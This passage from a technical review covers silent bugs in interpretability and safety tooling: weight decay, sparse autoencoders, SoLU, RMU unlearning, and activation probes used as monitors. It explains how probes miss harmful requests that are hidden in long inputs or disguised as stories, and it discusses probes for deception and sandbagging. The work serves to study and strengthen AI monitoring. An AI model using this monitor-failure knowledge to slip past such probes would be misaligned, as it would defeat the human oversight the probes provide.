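In a complete language model the symmetry is only approximate. Each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the original. If the stream doubles in size, the block still adds the same amount, so its relative effect halves.

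### Weight decay that changes the learning rate

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Its textbook purpose is to keep a model simple so that it doesn't overfit. With the basic optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, it amounts to adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights:

$$L_\lambda(w)=L(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

If a normalisation layer directly follows the weights, multiplying them by a positive constant $\alpha$ doesn't change the loss, so $L(\alpha w)=L(w)$. The weights (3, 4) have an L2 penalty of $25\lambda$ and the weights (0.3, 0.4) have a penalty of $0.25\lambda$, but both compute the same function. The penalty therefore doesn't favour simpler functions, as van Laarhoven showed in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017).

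It does change how fast the model learns. Write the weights as $w=\alpha w'$, where $w'$ has length 1. A gradient step on $L$ is then

$$\alpha w'\leftarrow\alpha w'-\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\nabla L(w')$$

and dividing by $\alpha$ gives

$$w'\leftarrow w'-\frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\nabla L(w')$$

Only the direction $w'$ affects the output, and it moves with an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Shrinking the weights tenfold raises this rate a hundredfold. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, largely removes the gradient's size from each step, so its effective learning rate is $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$, which rises only tenfold.

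Moving along $w$ doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to $w$ and, by Pythagoras's theorem, each step without weight decay makes $w$ longer. As $w$ grows, the effective learning rate falls towards zero. Weight decay counteracts the growth, and the length settles where the two balance. In van Laarhoven's model of this balance for stochastic gradient descent, $\lVert w\rVert$ is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, so the effective learning rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, and doubling the decay while halving the learning rate should make little difference. (The paper prints $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ for the effective rate, which must be a slip, because it also concludes that $\eta$ should vary as $1/\lambda$ to keep that rate constant.)

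Van Laarhoven tested this by training a small image classifier with a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. Settings with the same predicted effective learning rate had roughly the same test error. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the decay strength had almost no effect unless it was very large. *Norm matters* (2018) recovered the accuracy gained from weight decay by adjusting only the learning rate. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data without weight decay.

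Weight decay improved the results, so the training curves showed no sign of a problem. The derivation revealed the mismatch, and the experiments confirmed it.

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Weight decay raised the training loss at first but lowered it by the end, which is odd for a penalty meant to limit overfitting. Even without decay, the model barely overfit, with about the same loss on new text as on training text. Removing the decay and adjusting the learning rate to give the same effective rate reproduced the whole loss curve in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the runs without decay diverged midway, so weight decay also has a numerical benefit that the effective learning rate doesn't capture.

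Van Laarhoven's argument assumes an exact symmetry, which transformers lack, but its conclusion carries over well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 26 pairs of runs on models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The runs in each pair had different learning rates and weight sizes but the same effective learning rate. The median difference in loss within a pair was 0.0025 and the largest was below 0.005, while changing only the random seed in one set-up shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016.

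The symmetry can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues fixed the gains in the normalisation layers, which makes a model more nearly scale-invariant, the average difference rose from 0.005 to 0.018. The cause is still unknown. Their result also covers only the loss, so two matched models could still behave differently.

Weight decay remains useful, but a team that raises it during pretraining to stop a model from memorising private text would mainly be changing the learning-rate schedule. According to *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), decay can also unintentionally restrict the model by holding weight matrices at a size set by training noise instead of one suited to the data. The paper proposes giving the matrices separate, learnable scale factors.

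### Sparsity penalties that don't make features sparser

Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal vectors into parts that people can understand. An encoder gives each feature in a large dictionary an activation $f_i\ge 0$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector $x$ from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

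where $b$ is a learned offset. The researchers want few features to be active at once. The number of active features has no usable gradient, so the loss penalises the sum of their activations instead.

This loss has a loophole that doesn't need a normalisation layer. The decoder can grow to make up for smaller activations. Suppose two features are active, with activations of 3 and 1, and $\lambda=1$:

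| | Activations | Length of each $d_i$ | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 3 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| After rescaling | 0.3 and 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 |

The reconstruction is identical. In training, the penalty and the total loss would fall smoothly while the number of active features stayed the same, so a developer would see the fault only by plotting that number separately.

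*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) fixes the length of every decoder vector $d_i$ at 1, so the model can't lower the penalty by shrinking the activation $f_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to compensate. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) had already recommended the same remedy. Penalising $f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$ instead of $f_i$ would also work, because rescaling doesn't change the product.

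Fixing the lengths leaves a second bias, shrinkage. Take one feature with a true size of $a$ and a decoder vector of length 1. The loss is $(a-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is lowest at

$$f=a-\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $a=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the autoencoder outputs 0.5. This gives a loss of 0.75, while the correct output would give a loss of 1. The feature is still active, so the lower penalty has not increased sparsity. A feature of size 10 would shrink by only 5%, so the error also distorts comparisons between strong and weak features. As a result, a monitor that raises an alarm when a feature passes a threshold could miss weak cases.

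Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1990s. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Wright and Sharkey with identifying it in sparse autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure it by finding the single factor that would best rescale the reconstructions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests for it more directly by keeping the same active features and recalculating their sizes to minimise the reconstruction error. For an autoencoder trained with the usual penalty, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. The average size didn't change for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and need no penalty.

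Scaling the activations back up after training is only a partial fix, because the penalty can also distort the directions the autoencoder learns. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead split the encoder into a gate that selects the active features and a separate part that estimates their sizes. This lets them apply the penalty only to the gate.

Penalising the gate's output would have created another silent mismatch, because that output is a step function, either 0 or 1, and the penalty would have no gradient. The training loss therefore penalises the positive part of the gate's input, and includes a second reconstruction term so that the gate learns to detect useful features. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method needed about half as many active features for a similar quality of reconstruction, but each training step took up to 50% more computation.

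### An activation function undone by the next layer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the model itself to make it easier to interpret. Many neurons, the individual units in a feed-forward step, seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that models spread concepts over many neurons to represent more concepts than they have neurons. They replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, which makes this harder:

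$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax shrinks a concept spread evenly over several neurons more than a concept on one neuron. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly (4, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after it. But LayerNorm ignores the overall size of its input, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

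$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x))=\mathrm{LN}\left(x\odot\frac{e^{x}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}\right)=\mathrm{LN}(x\odot e^{x})$$

SoLU turns a concept spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1) into about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which is one-sixth as long as its output for (4, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm then subtracts the average and rescales the rest, which gives (1, −1, 1, −1) again. Because LayerNorm gives the outputs for both inputs the same length, later layers receive the spread-out concept at full strength.

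The usual measurements all looked good. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. At every size, the loss curve matched that of an ordinary model within 5% of its size. In a blinded test, evaluators looked at the text that most strongly activated each neuron and judged whether a single concept explained it. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest.

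Elhage and colleagues found the problem by looking at weak activations as well as strong ones, before and after the LayerNorm. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by hand for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result fits the algebra. The recovery in performance also suggested that the model had regained the ability that SoLU was meant to take away.

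Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it made more neurons understandable. But anyone who studied only the activations before the LayerNorm could have overlooked the remaining concepts and believed they understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can represent one concept when strongly active and many when weakly active.

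The original problem may also be smaller than it seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. This weakens the case for changing the activation function, but the LayerNorm would still have defeated the change.

### Unlearning with a target of fixed length

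RMU, the unlearning method that served as a comparison in the experiments on data filtering and gradient masking, is still one of the most widely used, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). The name stands for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It trains the model to replace its internal vectors for an unwanted topic with one fixed vector:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2$$

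Here $h$ is the vector at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is the original model's vector for the same text, $u$ is a random direction of length 1, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The second term keeps the vectors for other topics as they were.

The loss measures an absolute distance, but the next block receives a normalised vector, so the effect of a given change depends on the length of $h$. If training adds a component of length 6.5 at right angles to $h$, the direction of $h$ turns by 73 degrees when $h$ has length 2, but by only 9 degrees when it has length 40. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a setting that works in an early layer may do little in a later one.

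Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found this by applying RMU at every layer from 3 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with $c$ fixed at 6.5:

| Layers | Original length of $h$ on the unwanted topic | During training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | below 6.5 | length grows towards 6.5 and the forget loss converges | effective |
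| 11 to 31 | above 6.5 | length stays the same and the forget loss doesn't converge | ineffective |

The later layers would have to shorten $h$ to reach the target. This is probably difficult because the residual stream already contains the output of all earlier layers, and Dang and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it. The weight of 1,200 on the retain term also discouraged large changes.

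This fault shows in the training curves if developers plot the forget loss separately. A test of general knowledge would not reveal it, because a model that has barely changed keeps that knowledge. Only a test on the unwanted topic would show that the model had also kept the knowledge it was meant to lose.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple $\beta$ of the original vector's length, so the target grows with the layer. With $\beta=5$, it lowered average accuracy on hazardous biology questions by a further 15.6% in layers 11 to 31, and on hazardous cybersecurity questions by a further 9.6%. It also helped at layer 7, where ordinary RMU already worked well:

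| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Lower scores are better in the first two columns, and guessing would give 25%. Adaptive RMU lost a little more general knowledge, which fits Dang and colleagues' finding that larger values of $c$ improve forgetting but damage other abilities. Developers still have to choose $\beta$ by trial and error, but they no longer need to search for a new length at each layer.

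Later work treats the settings as dependent on the model and layer. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses Adaptive RMU as a standard baseline alongside the original. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the layers to update and the coefficient separately. A team that copies a coefficient of 6.5 from an earlier paper and changes only the layer could easily repeat the failure that Dang and colleagues found.

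The effect of a push along $u$ can also depend on the normalisation. The entries of $u$ start as random numbers between 0 and 1, so about three-quarters of its squared length lies along the direction in which every entry is equal. LayerNorm subtracts that component, so a push along $u$ would lose half its length before it reached the next block's layers. The four models Dang and colleagues tested use RMSNorm, which keeps the component.

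Even when RMU reaches its target, the squared error affects how easily the unlearning can be reversed. Its gradient is proportional to $h-cu$, which has large components along the directions where activations are strongest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that changes along these directions are easy to reverse. This may help explain why models treated with RMU regained their lost knowledge so quickly in the earlier comparisons.

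### A few numbers that dominate the loss

A squared error also depends heavily on outliers, and language models contain extreme ones, called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is a single entry whose size exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They usually occur at the first token or at punctuation. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* (2024) found them at the first full stop, or at the beginning-of-sequence token if the text began with one. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their appearance to one layer, where the feed-forward step greatly enlarges the first token's vector.

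Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one of size 100 and the rest of size 0.1. The large entry contributes 10,000 to the squared length and the other 4,095 together contribute about 41, so the large entry makes up 99.6% of the total. If this vector belongs to one token in a text of 512, and every entry in the other 511 vectors has size 0.1, the large entry makes up about a third of the summed squared length.

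In such a model, an RMU target with $c=6.5$ has entries of around 0.1, so the gradient of the squared error is about 200 for the massive activation and below 1 for every other entry. The loss therefore pushes hardest on an activation the model depends on, since setting massive activations to zero severely degrades performance.

If the loss covers the beginning-of-sequence token, the causal mask creates a further conflict. The vector at this token depends on the token alone, so it is the same whether or not the text is about the unwanted topic. The forget term pulls the vector towards $cu$, while the retain term pulls it back 1,200 times as strongly. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the total loss is lowest when the vector moves less than a thousandth of the way to $cu$. This leaves an error of nearly 10,000 in the forget loss, however well the model unlearns the topic at the other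 tokens.

Leaving these tokens out of the loss avoids the problem. Leaving out a fixed list of entries is less reliable, because the affected entries can differ even between versions of the same model. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds and found no overlap among their three largest entries.

Computing the loss after a normalisation layer causes the opposite problem. Backpropagation through the layer divides the gradient by the vector's root-mean-square size, which is 1.57 for the vector with the outlier and 0.1 for the others. The outlier's token therefore gets a gradient about 16 times weaker. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this relationship by removing large entries one at a time and measuring the gradient. The gradient's size multiplied by the vector's root-mean-square size stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95.

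Weight decay also affects the activation sizes that these losses depend on. When McClendon and colleagues continued a training run without it, the typical activation kept growing. With decay and a constant learning rate, it shrank by 11% over the same period. A target length that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture but a different decay setting.

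## Probes and edits applied at the wrong layer or token

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activations. Developers like probes as monitors because they add almost no compute once the model has processed the text. A model with 40 layers produces 40,000 residual-stream vectors for a text of 1,000 tokens. A probe usually reads one of these vectors, or an average over some tokens at one layer. If the code picks the wrong vector, the probe still trains and often beats chance.

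### Training a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used 450 prompts from XSTest, a test set that pairs safe and unsafe requests with the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). For each prompt, the code recorded the residual stream after one layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens. It standardised each entry of the resulting vector $x$, and a logistic regression then learned a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ for the score

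$$s=w\cdot x+b$$

A positive score means "unsafe". The score depends only on the part of $x$ along $w$. The usual measure of success is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5, and these probes reached between 0.88 and 0.93.

The developer has to choose a layer, one or more tokens, and a point within the layer, such as before or after a normalisation. The monitoring code then has to read from the same place.

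### Layer numbers that are off by one

Hugging Face's library can return all of a model's hidden states as a list. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the list starts with the output of the embedding step, which comes before the first layer. Tsatsos checked the library's code for Qwen2 and Llama models and found that the last entry comes after the final normalisation. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose 28 layers Tsatsos numbers from 0 to 27, the list looks like this:

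| Entry in the list | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | token embeddings, before any layer |
| 1 | residual stream after layer 0 |
| 20 | residual stream after layer 19 |
| 27 | residual stream after layer 26 |
| 28 | residual stream after layer 27, then normalised |

A probe trained on entry 20 receives vectors from the wrong layer if the monitoring code attaches it to the output of layer 20, which is entry 21. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so neighbouring vectors are usually similar and the accuracy may drop too little for anyone to notice. If the developer both trains and runs the probe on entry 20, the only error is the layer's label.

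Mistakes at the ends of the list are worse. In Llama and Qwen models, entry 0 depends only on the token itself. If every prompt ends with the same chat marker, a probe that reads entry 0 at that marker gets the same vector each time and can do no better than chance. Averaging over several tokens hides the mistake, because the average contains information about which words are present and the probe becomes a keyword detector. On XSTest, Tsatsos's text-only classifiers reached an AUC of 0.68 with single words and 0.73 with short character sequences. A developer could easily mistake a similar score from the probe for a weak signal inside the model.

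Normalisation changes the size of the vector a probe reads but not the probe's offset. Suppose $w\cdot x=8$ and $b=-5$, so the score $w\cdot x+b$ is 3 and the probe raises an alarm. If the monitoring code instead reads a normalised vector one-tenth as long, and the normalisation's gains are all 1, the score becomes $0.8-5=-4.2$ and the probe raises no alarm.

### Padding on the other side

Code that finds the last token of a text can have the same bug as the reward code described earlier. *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification*, by Sun, corrects a classifier built on BioGPT, a biomedical language model. The old code counted the real tokens and subtracted one to get the last token's zero-based index, which works only if the padding is on the right. With left padding, the classifier read an earlier token and returned what Sun calls "silently wrong logits and loss".

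In the France example, there are five real tokens, so the index is 4, which is the fifth position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right padding | France | capital | Paris | . | **end-of-sequence** | padding | padding |
| Left padding | padding | padding | France | capital | **Paris** | . | end-of-sequence |

The longest text in each batch has no padding, so the code reads it correctly. For a shorter text, the position it reads is off by the amount of padding, so the text's score depends on which other texts are in the batch. Running the same text alone and then in a batch with a longer one would expose the fault.

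Left and right padding are both common. Hugging Face's tokenisers pad on the right by default, but its text-generation pipeline now pads on the left for causal models (SemanticDiff, *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*). A developer could therefore train a probe on finished texts with right padding and run it during generation with left padding.

Padding also shifted the reading position in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which tested probes for locating the step where a model's reasoning goes wrong. Each reading came before the last token of its step, and the gap equaled the number of padding tokens in the text, up to 512. An early reading can't leak information from later steps, but it can miss the mistake.

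### Reading before the evidence appears

A causal model's vector at the last token of a question can't reflect the answer, because the model has not written it yet. If the model answers the same question ten times and gets it right six times, a probe at that token gives all ten answers the same score.

A probe at the wrong token can still look useful. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe at the end of the question reached an AUC of 0.76 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A probe at the last token of the answer reached only 0.71, although it could draw on the whole answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the vector at the end of the question encodes the model's general ability to answer it. The signal is real, but it measures how hard the question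 is for the model rather than whether a particular answer is right.

Some developers deliberately leave out the last tokens of a statement when they train a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained a deception probe by placing the same factual statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive. It left out the last five tokens, so in a sentence about the blue whale, the probe would stop before "largest" or "smallest". This prevented the probe from learning whether the statement was true and pushed it to learn the model's intent.

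### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that label each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results below are for ELMo, an early language model with two main layers:

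| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | first | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | first | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer is slightly better by accuracy, but the second is clearly better by selectivity because the first makes it easier to identify the word itself. Shrinking the neural network probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

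The control labels have to follow a rule that the probe can memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task only as one that gives inputs random labels. But if a developer drew a new random label for every example, no probe could predict the labels of unseen examples, so even a probe that had memorised words would appear selective.

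The rule also has to match the shortcut the developer is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied which vectors from a chain of thought help a model solve a task when copied into a run without reasoning. Vectors from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. One control therefore gave all vectors at the same position one random label. Another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

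A weakness of control tasks is that a random rule may still be easy to read from the model's vectors. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had marked as highly selective scored 74.48% on the random part-of-speech task. The vectors contain word identity, so a high control score doesn't come from the probe alone.

It also helps to compare probes with a text-only classifier. Tsatsos's probes beat the best such classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on a second set of prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm, even though neither the layer nor the token was obviously wrong.

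### How much the choice of token matters

Orgad and colleagues compared the usual reading positions with the exact answer tokens, the ones that would make the answer right or wrong if they changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", this is "Hartford". They chose the best layer separately for each position. The figures are AUCs, with Winobias testing pronoun resolution:

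| Position of the probe | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: maths | Llama 3: TriviaQA | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The gain over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18. Someone who tested only the last token on Mistral would have greatly underestimated how much the model's activations reveal about its errors. The method is harder to use in a live monitor because Orgad and colleagues needed another language model to find the exact answer.

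Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that a probe can instead read the last token of the first sentence, which takes less computation. This improved detection more for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, because Llama often kept writing until it reached the length limit. One of its answers began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the answer's last token reads the model's state after that reversal or, in other answers, after repetition and irrelevant detail.

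The best position depends on the signal. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* reports that averaging over generated tokens gave a more informative summary of the text than any single token. That result concerns general meaning, which can be spread over a whole passage. The correctness of a short answer may instead depend on one word.

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (November 2026) describe a way to look for good probe positions without labels. They tested it on two models that navigate a grid and write a chain of thought before each move. They chose words related to direction and used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a vector makes the model more likely to output. They call a position "loud" if the lens gives these words a high total probability. At every layer, probes predicted the next move better at loud positions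 than at random ones, by 0.12 to 0.16 in balanced accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and by up to 0.25 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The trend remained after they removed the direction words and the two tokens on either side. But the method depends on a good word list, and some signals that matter for safety may have no obvious vocabulary.

### Probes that fail on long inputs

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens avoids choosing one token, but it fails when the relevant passage is a small part of the input. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, while every other token scores −1. In a 300-token prompt, the average is 1 and the probe flags the request. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999 and the probe misses it.

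In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained most of their probes only on short prompts. To create long attacks, they put harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
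|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, after attention training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts because it almost never raised any alarm on them, so a team that measured only false alarms would have thought it excellent. Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring individual tokens instead causes too many false alarms, because each of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long prompt is another chance for one.

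Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token window for further work. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, so fixing how it combined tokens did not make it robust in general. Google has used these findings in probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini.

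### How much the choice of layer matters

Probe accuracy often changes little across a wide range of middle layers. For GPT-OSS-20B, Dimofte and colleagues found little change between layers 11 and 20, and the layer their method selected scored within 0.02 of the best. For Qwen2.5-14B, Tsatsos's selection procedure picked layers from 27 to 45, depending on which prompts it left out. Using layer 40 throughout lowered the average AUC only from 0.899 to 0.891.

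Wang, Cao and colleagues found that the choice of layer made a larger difference in detecting false answers. They compared seven rules for choosing a layer on five sets of questions. Depending on the rule, average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.73 for Llama and from 0.74 to 0.85 for Mistral. With the worst rule for Llama, the probe did slightly worse than a simple measure of word overlap. The best rule chose the layer at the first lasting peak in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent features it takes to describe the vectors. On Llama, its lead over picking the layer with the lowest validation loss was only 0.0003. The lead was larger on summaries, at 0.02 for Llama and 0.06 for Mistral.

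Different measures can also peak at different layers. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, AUC peaked at layer 23 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but a measure of usable information peaked at layer 28 for Qwen3-4B and layer 18 for Qwen3-8B.

Combining probes from several layers reduces the risk of relying on a badly chosen one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes deception probes that average the scores from six layers and drop any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or higher. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so this rule removes only layers where the probe has learned almost nothing, and all six layers passed. Extra layers may help little if they are close together. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compared probes on two and three adjacent layers and found a gain smaller than the margin of error.

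For deception, the training data can matter far more than placement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions. By Natarajan and colleagues' account, it scored above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. With the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues got only 0.52 on sandbagging. They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings and calculated how much of the variation in AUC each setting explained:

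| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used for training | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on the range of each setting. On Gemma, the only layers tested were 20, 25 and 31, so the analysis can't show what happens at layer 2 or after the final normalisation. But it does show that searching for a better layer won't fix a probe that has learned the wrong distinction. Probes trained directly on examples from each test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests, so the activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers.

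### Causal tracing and the layer to edit

Developers also have to choose a layer when they edit a model, for example to correct a fact. ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, changes one matrix in a single feed-forward step. They chose the layer with causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its internal vectors. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
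2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original vectors at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the tracing effect at that place.

A large effect suggests that the restored vectors carry the fact. On average, the effects were largest in early-to-middle layers, so ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. It seemed that editing this layer works because the model stores the fact there.

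Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this conclusion one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used ROME to replace each of 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly with a false one, at nine different layers in turn. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the maximum possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where tracing found the largest effects for that fact.

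Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The finding held for ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers as well as for ROME, which arguably left little variation to explain because its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Tracing might also explain little because replacing a fact is a different task from recovering one, so Hase and colleagues tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer from the noisy run, and forcing the true answer from a noisy prompt. The last task, which closely resembles causal tracing, gave the strongest link, but across all tasks and methods tracing explained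 at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. Causal tracing would then correctly find where the model carries a fact without showing where to change it. Tracing still helped identify a good token to edit, the last one in the subject's name. The experiments covered only simple English facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they don't rule out a closer link between tracing results and the best layer to edit for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

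Developers can mistake a successful edit for proof that they found where a model stores a fact. This is a safety risk when the fact is dangerous, because the edit may only override it and leave the original in other layers. Better results at one layer don't prove that the knowledge is stored there either. The unlearning method RMU worked better in early layers mainly because the vectors there were shorter.

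### Later layers that compensate

Another common way to find out what a component does is to remove it, which is called ablation. The size of the resulting change in the output may not reflect the component's importance, because later layers respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and so could teach it to cope with missing parts.

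Suppose an attention head directly adds 2 points to the score of the correct answer. After a developer removes it, later layers add 1.4 points more than before. The score falls by only 0.6, so the head appears less than a third as important as it was in the intact model.

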